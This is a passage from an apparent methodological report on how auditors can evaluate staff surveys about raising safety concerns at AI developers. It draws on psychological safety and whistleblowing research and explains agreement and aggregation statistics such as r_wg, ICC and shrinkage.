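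Scales attributed to Edmondson sometimes differ from the one she published. *The impact of team psychological safety, occupational coping efficacy, and job satisfaction* attributes a scale with 16 items and four dimensions to her. The Italian version in *The Relationship Between Well-Being and MountainTherapy in Practitioners of Mental Health Departments* has seven items but two dimensions, and one item, "I feel free to be completely myself at work", is not among Edmondson's seven. One dimension had an alpha of only .60 in one of the two groups studied. An auditor therefore has to ask for the items even if a company says that it used "the Edmondson scale".

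This also limits how much an auditor can rely on the literature as a whole. A reading list from UC San Diego includes a 2017 meta-analysis of psychological safety by Frazier and colleagues. A meta-analysis combines many studies to estimate how strongly, on average, two things are related. Strong average relationships would support the idea that psychological safety matters at work, but would not show that a particular translation or adaptation measures it properly at one company.

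### Questions for an AI developer

None of Edmondson's items would detect the engineer's fear of going over her manager's head. The questionnaire used in *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2008) partly deals with this problem because it has separate questions about the management of the unit and of the hospital. A survey at an AI developer needs at least that much separation, as well as questions about the developer's channels for raising concerns and its safety framework, which neither Edmondson's items nor the four NHS questions cover.

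The eight items below are illustrative, and nobody has validated them. They cover the three parts of the EU code's indicator (comfort, awareness of channels and understanding of the framework), and the last item adds expected action.

| | Illustrative item | What it covers | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In my team, I can say that I think a safety test was inadequate. | Comfort: team | Agreement scale |
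| 2 | I could take a concern about severe risks from our models over my manager's head without suffering for it. | Comfort: management | Agreement scale |
| 3 | People here who question a release date pay for it later. | Comfort: company | Agreement scale, reversed, with "don't know" |
| 4 | Your manager tells you to drop a concern about a dangerous-capability test. Whom can you contact under company policy? | Awareness of channels | List of real and invented channels, with "don't know" |
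| 5 | Which of these channels lets you report without giving your name? | Awareness of channels | Same list |
| 6 | A test that our safety framework requires has ended early. What has to happen before release? | Understanding of the framework | Four options, with "don't know" |
| 7 | Who can approve the release of a model that has reached a risk threshold in our framework? | Understanding of the framework | Four options, with "don't know" |
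| 8 | If I reported that a required safety test was incomplete, the company would investigate before releasing the model. | Expected action | Agreement scale, with "don't know" |

The company should report how many people answered each of items 4 to 7 correctly, and should report items 1 to 3 individually. If staff feel safe in their teams but dread going over their managers' heads, their answers to items 1 to 3 will correlate only weakly and alpha will be low. That low alpha is informative, and an analyst who deleted item 2 to raise it would remove what the auditor most needs to know.

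Item 3 is meant to catch people who agree with everything. It avoids "not" and "no one" because negative wording caused problems in the Spanish study, but it could still fail the way the Japanese item did. The company should be ready to report it separately or replace it.

Piloting would start with cognitive interviews, in which people explain aloud what they think each question means. About a dozen might be enough at first, if they include new staff, managers, contractors and people who work in a second language. Seniority could change how people understand item 2. A junior engineer might take going over her manager's head to mean writing to a director she has never met, while a director might think of an informal chat with the chief executive. Former employees would also be useful to interview, since they risk less by saying which answers they would have been afraid to give.

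Someone also has to write the answer key for items 4 to 7 from the current policies and framework. If the people responsible for the framework can't agree on who may approve a release, the framework has a fault that they should fix before testing anyone else's understanding of it.

The next stage is a trial with more people. Wu, Hua and colleagues (2022) set a good example with the AHRQ survey in *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version of the revised surveys*. After translating the survey, they had experts assess the items over two rounds, held cognitive interviews, recruited 1,013 nurses and invited 200 of them to answer again. Hata and colleagues, by contrast, piloted their translation on five people, and the problem with the item about mistakes appeared only in the full data.

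A trial also shows which questions people skip. In Scotland's health and social care survey, 98% of those who completed the questionnaire answered the two optional questions on raising concerns, according to the Scottish Government's *iMatter Health & Social Care Staff Experience Survey 2025*. If a fifth of an AI developer's staff left item 2 blank in the trial, the company should find out why before using that item.

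Factor analysis and tests of invariance usually need hundreds of respondents, more than a forty-person safety team can supply. Several developers could pool their pilot data if they used identical wording. Until they do, comparisons between the safety team and other employees depend largely on the interviews, and auditors should treat small differences with caution.

The wording should stay fixed after the pilot. When the NHS changed three staff survey questions on other subjects in 2025, the Survey Coordination Centre stopped reporting trends for them because earlier answers were no longer comparable. A developer that rewords item 2 after a bad year would also make its new results impossible to compare with earlier ones, so the auditor should ask for every version of the questionnaire and the reason for each change.

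## Do people who say they would raise a concern do so?

Most of the attitude questions in these surveys ask employees what they could do, what they would do or what they expect to happen, so even an honest answer is only a prediction. An engineer may sincerely believe that she would report a shortened safety test, yet keep quiet when it happens in the week before a launch. Researchers have compared such predictions with actual behavior in a laboratory, among employees who suspected fraud and, less thoroughly, in hospitals.

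### An unethical request in Amsterdam

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012, *To defy or not to defy*) staged an unethical request to students at the VU University in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter met each student alone, asked for the names of a few fellow students and said he wanted to repeat a study of sensory deprivation. He said that the first participants had panicked, that some had hallucinated and that he had ignored two requests to stop. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading the fellow students to take part, without mentioning the negative effects. The student had three minutes to think, then seven minutes in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and research committee forms. Anyone who thought the study unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously.

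Students who posted a form counted as whistleblowers, even if they had also written the message. The researchers gave a separate group of 138 students from the same university a detailed description of the situation and asked what they would do and what the average student there would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What 149 students did |
|---|---|---|---|
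| Comply | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Almost two thirds of those asked to predict their own behavior expected to report the experimenter. Only 14 of the 149 students who met him did so, and nine of those had written the message first. Predictions about the average student were lower, but still four times the actual rate. A survey that asks about "people here" instead of "you" may therefore get less optimistic answers, but they could still greatly overstate how many people would raise a concern.

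Reporting was about as easy as it could be for the students, since the form was in the room and the experimenter had no power over anyone's career. The engineer has more to lose, but she also knows far more about her test than the students knew about sensory deprivation, and her job may require her to report problems with it. She could therefore be more or less likely to report than they were.

Inattention, as well as lack of courage, may explain part of the gap. The students who made predictions had read a description that presumably mentioned the forms, whereas the others had to notice them. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspected that, after refusing, many students paid little attention to their surroundings and never considered doing more. Similarly, a survey question about the hotline reminds employees that it exists, but they may get no such reminder when they need it.

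These percentages don't apply to other settings. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Defying Unjust Authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, and only 30% obeyed throughout. The 2012 study found no significant personality differences between those who complied, refused and reported, although 14 whistleblowers are too few to rule such differences out. A company's claim that it hires principled people therefore gives an auditor little reason to expect them to speak up.

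### Employees who had something to report

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, meta-analyzed 193 correlations from 26 samples of 18,781 people, with some samples covering whistleblowing intentions and others actual whistleblowing. Characteristics of the person, the context and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to intentions than to actual whistleblowing. An AI developer might show that its teams with the best climate scores also have the most staff who say they would report a problem, but on this evidence the link between climate and actual reporting is probably weaker than the link between climate and stated willingness.

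Oelrich (2021) points out in *Intention without action* that the samples in this comparison came from studies with different designs, and that for several characteristics the meta-analysis had data on only intentions or only conduct. Some of the difference may therefore come from the studies themselves.

Oelrich tried to avoid this problem by asking 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia closely matched questions. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and these employees said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To compare the groups, Oelrich counted an actual report as 5 and silence as 1. The average was 2.70 for real cases and 3.35 for imagined ones. An average of 2.70 means that about 42% of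 those with a real suspicion had reported it.

The gap was statistically significant but small (effect size r = .12, where 0 means no difference). It was much smaller than the gap in Amsterdam, perhaps because the employees were more modest in their predictions. The sample sizes in Oelrich's analysis imply that about 36% of those who imagined a case chose "undecided". A survey that allowed only "yes" or "no" would not have shown that they were unsure.

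Oelrich also asked people how much they had feared, or would fear, bad consequences at work, a superficial investigation and a breach of confidentiality. Each extra point of fear on this five-point scale was associated with a drop in reporting of 0.32, or about eight percentage points, in real cases, but only 0.08 in imagined ones. Oelrich concluded that people underestimate how strongly fear will affect them. If so, a survey could measure fear accurately and still overstate how many people would speak up.

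Three things weaken this result. When Oelrich used a different statistical model and kept only the people who had answered "very likely" or "very unlikely", the two effects of fear no longer differed significantly. People who stayed silent may also remember more fear than they felt, since fear gives them a reason for their silence. Finally, the questions were about people's current company, so the data left out anyone who had reported a crime there and then lost their job.

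Compliance measures, such as training, a code of conduct and a compliance officer, were associated with more reporting in both groups but had no significant relationship with fear. An AI developer that advertises its hotline well might therefore receive more reports without making its staff less afraid.

### Watching people speak up in simulations

Hospitals can directly observe whether staff speak up by running simulations in which an actor makes a deliberate mistake while staff treat a manikin. Such studies are uncommon, and most of the research covered in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* consists of questionnaires that staff answered once. One exception is a 2021 study by Lemke and colleagues, who observed 49 anaesthesia staff in Switzerland.

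*U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022) describes a trial designed to measure both whether people intend to speak up and whether they do. Anaesthesia teams put a manikin to sleep twice while a doctor who was in on the plan broke minor hygiene rules. Between the two rounds, one group received information about hygiene, and the other also reflected on what stops them from speaking up and learned a simple way to do it. A trial like this can show when training makes people say they are more willing to speak up but doesn't make them more likely to do so.

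Even advance notice may not be enough to make people speak up. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions to improve psychological safety, speaking up and voice behaviour* describes a simulation study in which Pian-Smith and colleagues told anaesthesiologists that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up. The participants spoke up less than the researchers had expected. They improved after a workshop, but Raemer and colleagues found no significant change in a similar study. In both studies, participants were less likely to challenge a circulating nurse, who assists from outside the sterile area, than to challenge other colleagues. A general survey item such as "I speak up when I see a problem" would not capture this difference.

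Simulations have weaknesses too, since participants know that someone is watching and that no patient is at risk. An AI developer could run a similar exercise by leaving a required step out of a practice evaluation and seeing who objects. It would have to tell staff in advance that such exercises take place, or they might reasonably trust the company less.

### Why better-led units recorded more errors

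When Edmondson studied medication errors in hospitals, she expected teams with good survey scores to make fewer mistakes, but she found the opposite. An auditor who checks a survey against outcomes could therefore be misled by assuming that good scores go with fewer mistakes. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her 1996 paper.

Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two hospitals. They read patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential reports. Errors that harmed patients, or could have, ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Error rates were higher in units whose members gave better ratings to the nurse manager's coaching, relationships within the unit and the unit's performance,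 with correlations of .74 to .76. The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson thought people in the better-led units hid fewer of their errors. If one unit makes 10 errors and its staff reveal 80% of them, it will record 8. If another makes 20 and its staff reveal 20%, it will record only 4, despite making twice as many.

Several of her results fit this interpretation. The correlation with the nurse manager's coaching was .79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but .31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in the charts. Drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to the survey scores. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except in one unit.

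Eight units are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard approximation, a correlation of .74 across eight units has a 95% confidence interval from about .05 to .95, and the difference between .79 and .31 could easily be chance. The item about having mistakes held against you, which is closest to the fear an auditor worries about, had a nonsignificant correlation of .44. The study also can't show whether the open units made fewer errors because, as Edmondson acknowledged, she could not separate the errors people made from those the investigators detected. A larger study would have the same problem if it relied on errors that staff had chosen to reveal.

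At an AI developer, a high number of reported concerns is consistent with a good survey score. A team may report more because its members are willing to speak up, and a company that rewards managers for low numbers gives them a reason to discourage reports. Few reports combined with a poor score is more worrying. A better check would resemble the chart review. The auditor could compare the logs of a sample of safety tests with their plans, look for unexplained departures and find out how many of them anyone had raised.

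### "Would you?" and "did you?"

A survey can also ask about conduct directly, as does the Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire, developed in Switzerland. According to *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, it covers concerns people have had, how often they spoke up or held back, the climate at their workplace and what they expect they would do. In *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019) used eleven items on behaviour and eleven on climate. Staff at six Swiss hospitals completed 817 questionnaires.

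Survey respondents do admit to staying silent. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate in Clinical Settings* covers 771 healthcare trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. In the previous month, 88.3% had had a concern about patient safety, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, a survey of 118 nursing students, most reported staying silent, and the more advanced students were less likely to speak up.

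An analyst can check whether people who rate the climate well also say, in the same survey, that they have spoken up. Among the 771 trainees, those who found their environment more encouraging were more likely to say they had. This doesn't show that the climate caused them to speak up, because someone who was thanked for raising a concern would also rate the climate higher.

An AI developer could ask its staff four questions about the past year:

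1. Did you have a concern that a safety test was inadequate or that the company was not following its safety framework?
2. Thinking of the most serious one, whom did you tell, if anyone?
3. What happened to the concern?
4. What happened to you?

Suppose 70 of the 280 respondents in the earlier example had a concern, 42 of them told someone who could act on it, and 20 of those 42 know of a response. The company can still report that 80% of respondents feel able to question a test, but only 60% of those with a concern raised it, and 29% raised it and know of a response. The first question also separates the 210 people who had nothing to raise from the 28 who had a concern but didn't raise it, while a "would you" question combines the two groups.

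The third question is necessary because speaking up may achieve nothing. *Senior doctors fear speaking up at hospital under patient safety investigation* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a staff survey that Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge ran during a review of a surgeon accused of harming children. A consultant had raised concerns about the surgeon in 2015, but the hospital did not act on them properly. A survey that stopped at the second question would have counted that consultant as a success. In the hospital's survey, senior doctors said they feared for their careers or expected that nothing would happen.

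The survey should let people who told nobody say why. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, covered a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues of employees who had seen wrongdoing. It suggests that companies should teach staff what counts as enough evidence, prevent colleagues from dismissing each other's concerns and give people more reason to think they can change something. Each suggestion points to a possible reason for silence, and the survey should list these reasons alongside fear. It should also list "someone else had already raised it", since that kind of silence may be harmless.

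Questions about past events also have drawbacks. Serious concerns may be rare. If four people in a forty-person test team had one last year, one person's decision changes the share who spoke up by 25 percentage points. Defining a concern more broadly yields more cases, but mostly minor ones, and people who point out a typo in a report may still keep quiet about a shortened test. "Would you" questions remain useful because everyone can answer them, including new staff and people who have never had a serious concern.

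People also forget or reinterpret what happened. The engineer may not remember a doubt that her manager settled over lunch, or may have persuaded herself that the test was adequate. Bocchiaro and colleagues are wary of accounts collected long after an event because people can later explain their conduct in ways that have little to do with their motives at the time. Asking about the past month, as in the trainee survey, makes forgetting less likely but leaves fewer events to ask about.

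The most serious drawback is that answering can put employees at risk. A detailed answer can identify its writer, as a specific allegation can, and an engineer who admits that she said nothing may be admitting a breach of company policy. Employees may therefore skip the question or answer it untruthfully. The company could reduce the risk by offering fixed answers instead of text boxes and by leaving out the date and the name of the model. The survey would still miss employees who spoke up and then left, so the auditor should put the same four questions to people who have left in the past year.

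## How are individual answers turned into team and company scores?

An auditor usually sees survey answers only after they have been averaged, first within teams and then across the company. If an engineer strongly disagrees that she can question a safety test, the auditor may see only a team score of 4.0 out of 5 and a company score of 80% favourable, and can't tell from either that she answered this way.

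### When a team average means something

Edmondson treated individual answers as a measure of a team only under two conditions. The concept has to make sense for a team, as team size does but a person's own motivation does not. Members of the same team also have to answer more like each other than like people in other teams. Psychological safety met both conditions in her study of 51 teams. About 39% of the variation in individual scores was between teams, compared with 3% for motivation and 4% for job involvement.

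*Data Aggregation in Team Research* (Nijstad, Homan and colleagues, 2025) explains why averaging requires agreement. Researchers who average safety scores assume that something real about the team causes its members' answers. Each member is then like a thermometer in the same room, so differences between their answers count as error, which averaging reduces. Age diversity is a different kind of team property, because researchers don't expect members to be the same age and want to measure the spread itself.

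Members of the same team are not always treated alike, however. A manager may welcome doubts from senior researchers but punish contractors for raising them. In that case, the differences between their answers accurately reflect how they are treated, and the team average matches neither group's experience.

Item wording also affects how much teammates agree with each other. They tend to agree more about "members of this team can question a test" than about "I can question a test". Nijstad and colleagues mostly recommend the team wording when researchers care only about differences between teams. An auditor also cares about differences within teams, since a confident colleague might sincerely report that the team is safe while an engineer on it knows that she is not safe herself. This is a reason to keep some items in the first person, even though measured agreement will be lower.

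### Measuring agreement within a team

The most common measure of within-team agreement is r_wg, which compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected from random answers)

If people chose at random among A equally likely answer options, the expected variance would be (A² − 1) / 12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. An r_wg of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers are as spread out as random ones.

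Suppose two teams of eight respond to the item "In my team, I can say that I think a safety test was inadequate." Everyone in the united team answers 4 ("agree"). In the split team, six people answer 5 ("strongly agree") and two answer 1 ("strongly disagree").

| | United team | Split team |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Variance | 0 | 3.43 |
| r_wg | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| Percent favourable | 100% | 75% |

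In the split team, six answers lie 1 point from the average and two lie 3 points away, so the squared distances add up to 6 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 24. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of people, gives a variance of 3.43 and an r_wg of 1 − 3.43/2 = −0.71. Some analysts divide by 8 instead, which gives a variance of 3.0 and an r_wg of −0.50.

A negative r_wg means that the answers are more spread out than random ones. The index's developers attributed such values to sampling error and suggested resetting them to 0. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, considers this a loss of information, because a negative value suggests that people have clustered at opposite ends of the scale. He also describes an alternative index, a_wg, which compares the variance with the largest one possible for a team with that average. The split team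 scores −1 on it, the lowest possible value, because eight people with an average of 4.0 cannot disagree more than these eight do.

Percent favourable is more useful than the average here because it separates the two teams. But it would still be 75% if the two dissenters had answered 3 ("neither agree nor disagree"). An auditor therefore needs the number of people who chose each option, as well as any summary figure.

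The two people who answered 1 should interest the auditor most. An admission of fear is stronger evidence than a reassuring answer. These two may also be the only members of the team who have ever questioned a test, in which case they know what happens to people who do and the other six are guessing. And if only one person noticed that a test was shortened, her silence is enough to keep it secret.

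The explanation may be less worrying. The two might have read the scale backwards, or they might be in a personal quarrel unrelated to safety. Nijstad and colleagues suggest that a single very low psychological safety score may come from someone the team socially excludes. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but an auditor who saw only the 4.0 would have no reason to investigate.

### Measuring differences between teams

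Two other statistics, both called intraclass correlations, describe a whole set of teams. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between teams:

ICC(1) = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams)

ICC(2) is the reliability of the team averages, meaning how dependably they tell one team from another. With k respondents per team, it is:

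ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Edmondson's figure of 39% is an ICC(1) of .39. With about eight respondents per team, it implies an ICC(2) of about .84, so most of the differences between her team averages were real. *The Enactment of Knowledge Sharing*, which also used a seven-item scale, reports an ICC(1) of .213 and an ICC(2) of .619. By the same formula, an ICC(1) of .25 gives an ICC(2) of .57 for teams of four, .73 for teams of eight and .93 for teams of forty. Small teams are therefore harder to tell apart than large ones, even if psychological safety differs just as much between them.

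ICC can also be low when team members agree with each other but all the teams are alike. If employees on every team at an AI developer were equally afraid to raise concerns, ICC(1) would be about 0. A company therefore could not use a low ICC as evidence that its employees feel safe, or even that they disagree.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers customarily average a team's answers only if r_wg, which measures how closely the members agree, is at least .70. O'Neill traces this threshold to a 1987 personal communication, essentially a phone call. Others defended it by analogy with the .70 that many researchers require for reliability, but reliability concerns consistency rather than agreement. For example, two people whose answers always differ by exactly two points are perfectly consistent, even though they never give the same answer.

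In *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement*, LeBreton and Senter proposed graded bands instead. An r_wg up to .30 shows a lack of agreement, up to .50 weak agreement, up to .70 moderate, up to .90 strong, and anything higher very strong. For ICC(1), values of .01, .10 and .25 count as small, moderate and large effects. For ICC(2), researchers want at least .60 or .70, but Nijstad and colleagues found an average of only .58 in studies from five leading journals. *The Enactment of Knowledge Sharing* averaged its answers despite falling short of .70, on the ground that psychological safety is in theory a property of the team.

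The same r_wg can reflect very different levels of agreement, depending on how the analyst calculated it. The multi-item version rises with the number of items. If the variance of answers to each item is on average three quarters of what random answers would produce, r_wg is .25 for one item, .63 for five and .77 for ten. For seven items, the length of Edmondson's scale, it is .70. A team could therefore meet the customary cutoff of .70 with answers that are not much closer together than chance.

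The r_wg score also depends on what counts as random answering. People who answer without much thought, or who want to please, do not spread their answers evenly over the scale. If such people chose the five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", 5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 25% of the time, the expected variance would be 1.34 instead of 2. A team with a variance of 0.6 would then have an r_wg of .55 instead of .70. As O'Neill notes, fixed cut-offs discourage researchers from choosing the more demanding comparison. A company that wants to show that its teams are united also has an incentive to avoid it.

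High averages also raise r_wg, because people whose answers are all near the top of the scale have little room to differ. One check is to compare real teams with groups drawn at random from the same workforce. If eight randomly chosen employees agree as closely as the eight members of a team, the team's agreement reflects how people answer across the company and is weak evidence about the team itself.

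Cut-offs can do direct harm in an audit if analysts use them to discard data. Nijstad and colleagues mention a study that removed every team with an r_wg below .50. A personnel department that did the same would delete the split team from its report. Nijstad and colleagues recommend investigating low agreement instead, first checking whether the answers are scattered, fall into two camps or include one outlier. They would then look for what sets the people who deviate apart, such as being new to the team. In an audit, that last step could expose a respondent, so it is safer to examine the team's circumstances than to identify who gave the low scores.

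### Agreement as a finding in its own right

In the research described so far, agreement is a condition for using the average. *Effects of Consensus on Leader–Member Exchange (LMX) Within Nursing Teams* contrasts this approach with studying agreement itself. Both approaches come from the organisational researcher David Chan. Researchers call the average the level of a climate and the degree of agreement its strength, so the united and split teams have climates of the same level but very different strength. *Temporal dynamics of justice climate and team innovation* makes the same point about fairness, comparing a team whose members all report moderate fairness with one in which some report a lot and others little.

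Agreement among staff (strength) can change while the average score (level) stays the same. *Patient safety climate profiles across time* (Mascherek and Schwappach, 2017) surveyed staff at two Swiss hospitals twice, 15 months apart, during a programme to introduce a surgical checklist. At one hospital, the average stayed at 3.7 on a five-point scale, but agreement fell from .85 to .80 overall and fell at each of its three locations. At the other, agreement rose slightly, and the average rose from 3.7 to 4.0 in the operating rooms but stayed at 3.7 on the wards.

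These changes were small, and agreement remained strong by the usual bands. Different people may have answered in each round, so the opinions of the hospital's staff had not necessarily diverged. One location shows more clearly why a single statistic is not enough. Its average was 4.0 both times, and r_wg fell only from .84 to .82. But the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.3 to 0.8, and the share of people with very low scores rose from zero to 7.7%, which is what one person in thirteen would produce. Mascherek and Schwappach recommend reporting the level, the strength and the shape of the distribution together, and an auditor could reasonably ask for the same.

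There is some evidence that climate strength matters for outcomes. *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU* found that strength was related to how long infants with very low birth weight stayed in neonatal intensive care units, and that it altered the relationship between the level of the climate and length of stay. The link may not carry over to the reporting of shortened safety tests, which is a very different outcome from length of hospital stay.

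Mascherek and Schwappach say that studies consistently treat a strong climate, meaning one where team members agree, as good even when the shared view is very negative, because a team that agrees on its problems may be open to fixing them. That makes sense for a hospital planning an improvement programme, but for an auditor, a dangerous-capability team that is unanimously afraid is about the worst possible result, since nobody is left to raise the alarm. In the split team, six people might still raise it if they know about the problem.

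### What a company average hides

In the earlier example, 224 of 280 respondents (80%) agreed that they could question a test. Suppose 40 of them run dangerous-capability tests and only 12 of those agreed. Among the other 240 respondents, 212 (88%) would have agreed. The company's score of 80% would be accurate, even though only 30% of the people whose concerns matter most for the safety framework agreed.

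The company figure can hide changes over time in the same way. If the test team and everyone else had scored 80% the year before, the drop in the team's score would have lowered the company figure by only seven percentage points. An improvement of about eight points among the other employees would have offset it completely.

A company average gives every respondent equal weight, but the ability to spot a severe risk is concentrated in a few teams. The auditor should name those teams before seeing any results. They would probably include the people who evaluate models, the security staff who protect the model weights and those who prepare release decisions. Choosing them afterwards would let the auditor hunt for a bad score or let the company steer attention towards a good one. The company may withhold results for very small teams to protect anonymity, which has to be weighed against the need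 for team-level detail.

### Steadying the scores of small teams

Small teams' scores vary a lot by chance. The standard error of an average, its typical chance error, is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With a standard deviation of 1, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.12 points either side of the average for 280 respondents, 0.32 for 40 and 0.84 for eight. Percent favourable is just as unstable. In a team of eight, each person's answer accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and the interval around the split team's 75% runs from about 41% to 93%.

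Sampling error still matters when all eight members have answered, because their answers record only what the team said that day and the auditor wants to know about the team's usual conditions. Someone might have answered differently a week later or understood the item another way. The interval roughly indicates the size of this chance variation. It does not cover errors that push everyone's answers in the same direction, such as those caused by fear of being identified.

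Chance also makes the lowest-scoring team in a company look less safe than it is. If a developer had fifty teams of eight, all equally safe with a true average of 4.0, the lowest team would typically score about 3.2, and a manager who acted on that score would be responding to random variation.

Analysts can correct for this by shrinkage, which moves each team's score part of the way towards the company average. In its simplest form:

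steadied score = company average + ICC(2) × (team average − company average)

A team's average moves further toward the company average when it is less reliable. If the company average is 4.0, ICC(1) is .25 and an evaluation team of eight averages 2.5, the team's ICC(2) is .73 and its adjusted score is 4.0 − 0.73 × 1.5, or 2.9. With forty respondents, the same team average would become 2.6. Nijstad and colleagues recommend such estimates in some circumstances because they are more accurate than plain averages, but none of the studies they examined had used them.

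The correction improves accuracy on average across all teams, but it may be wrong for the team an auditor cares about. The simple formula treats the evaluation team as an ordinary team whose score was low by chance. If the score is low because the team is under pressure to finish tests before a launch, moving it towards the sales department's score makes little sense.

This gets worse when people don't respond. Suppose only four of the eight evaluators respond, because the others are afraid to, and the average is still 2.5. ICC(2) falls to .57 and the steadied score rises to 3.1, so the missing responses make the team look safer.

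The auditor should therefore ask for the unadjusted averages and response counts alongside any steadied scores. Analysts can also include each team's type of work in the model, so that a safety team's score moves towards those of other safety teams. This helps only if the company has several safety teams and not all of them are afraid to speak up. Steadied scores are reasonable for ranking fifty teams, but they are a poor basis for concluding that the team testing for dangerous capabilities has no problem.

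### Benchmarks and pass marks

To judge whether even a precise score is good, an auditor needs something to compare it with, such as other firms' scores, the company's own past scores or a fixed pass mark. The EU code sets no threshold, and AI developers have no established benchmark of their own.

Comparing companies requires the same questions, similar respondents and similar conditions of anonymity. If an AI developer scored 80% on its own survey, comparing that with the NHS's 71.5% for raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice would mean very little, because the questions and the jobs differ. Other AI developers would be a better reference group if they published results from a shared questionnaire. But there are few of them, and staff at even the highest-scoring company could still be afraid to raise concerns. A ranking would also give each company a reason to coax its staff into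 favourable answers.

Comparing a company's scores with its own past scores avoids some of these problems, as long as the survey items stay the same. But if the standard deviation is 1, the average for a team of eight would have to change by about one point on a five-point scale before the change clearly exceeded chance. Matching each person's answers across years would make the comparison more precise. The Swiss hospitals tried this by asking staff to create a code from parts of their parents' birthdates and initials, but an engineer who fears that someone will trace her answers may not want to provide those details.

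A team's scores can also improve because the people who said they could not speak up have left. Suppose the two people who answered 1 in the split team resign and nobody replaces them. If the other six give the same answers next year, the average rises from 4.0 to 5.0, percent favourable rises from 75% to 100% and r_wg becomes 1. Any comparison over time should therefore include the number of people who left each team and, where possible, interviews with them.

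Hospital researchers use a fixed threshold. In the Swiss study, a safety climate counts as problematic if more than 10% of people score 2 or lower on the five-point scale. Mascherek and Schwappach point out that the percentage of low scorers depends on group size. In a team of eight, one low scorer is enough to exceed the threshold. Among 280 respondents, 28 people could score that low without exceeding it, and all 28 could be in the forty-person test team.

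To justify a pass mark for AI developers, researchers would need to show that companies or teams scoring below it leave serious concerns unreported more often. They would need a tested questionnaire, results from many teams and an independent count of the problems that staff could have reported. A pass mark borrowed from hospitals would lack this evidence, and its precision would make it look better founded than it is.

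An auditor can still set rules before the survey for when to investigate further. For example, the auditor and the company could agree that if anyone on the evaluation team strongly disagrees that they could take a concern to someone above their manager, the auditor will interview every member of that team in private. Interviewing everyone protects the person who gave the answer. A team does not pass just because nobody strongly disagrees.

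## Do employees answer truthfully about fear of retaliation?

Employees who fear retaliation may hide that fear in a survey. Survey researchers have developed methods that let people report the fear without revealing to anyone that they have it, but these methods give less precise estimates, and some work poorly.

### Looking good and being traced

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that looks good or safe instead of the true one. *Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) points out that it can make surveys underestimate what people are ashamed of and overestimate what they are proud of. An engineer who believes that good engineers speak up may agree that she would speak up, even on a paper form that nobody could link to her.

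Employees' fear of being traced depends on who might find out what they said. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) uses "sensitivity bias" as the broader term for people withholding the truth because others might judge or punish them. If an engineer worries that her manager will see her answer, better protection against being traced should make her more candid. It will help less if she doesn't want to admit the fear to herself.

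Surveys offer three degrees of protection. In an identified survey, the answers carry the respondent's name. In a confidential one, whoever runs the survey could link answers to people but promises not to reveal who gave which answers. In an anonymous one, nobody can make the link. A company that sends each employee a personal link and stores it with the answers is running a confidential survey at best, even if it calls the survey anonymous. An anonymous survey may produce the same answers as an identified one if employees don't believe it is anonymous.

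Employees would presumably admit the most in anonymous surveys and the least in identified ones. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this idea in a telephone survey of garment workers in Bangladesh. The survey left out questions about the worker's supervisor and production team for a random subset of respondents. Reports of physical harassment were about 3 percentage points higher in this group, which could be due to chance, and reports of threats and sexual harassment barely differed. But the interviewers called numbers that the employer had supplied, so no version of the survey was anonymous. The result suggests that removing a few identifying questions from a confidential survey may do little to increase reporting, but it doesn't show whether full anonymity would do more.

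Boudreau and colleagues also count legitimate action by the company as a kind of leak. Suppose a developer's survey finds fear in a five-person team, and the company sends the team's manager on a training course. The manager may try to guess who complained, even though nobody has seen the individual responses. Anonymity can't prevent this, and publishing results for small groups can also expose people.

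### Other motives at an AI developer

Staff at AI developers may also have reasons other than fear of being identified to answer less candidly. How much these reasons matter is conjecture.

Employees who hold equity in the developer have a financial reason to give reassuring answers. But when 400 people respond, one answer changes the result by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the incentive is weak unless many colleagues think the same way or the auditor looks at a very small team.

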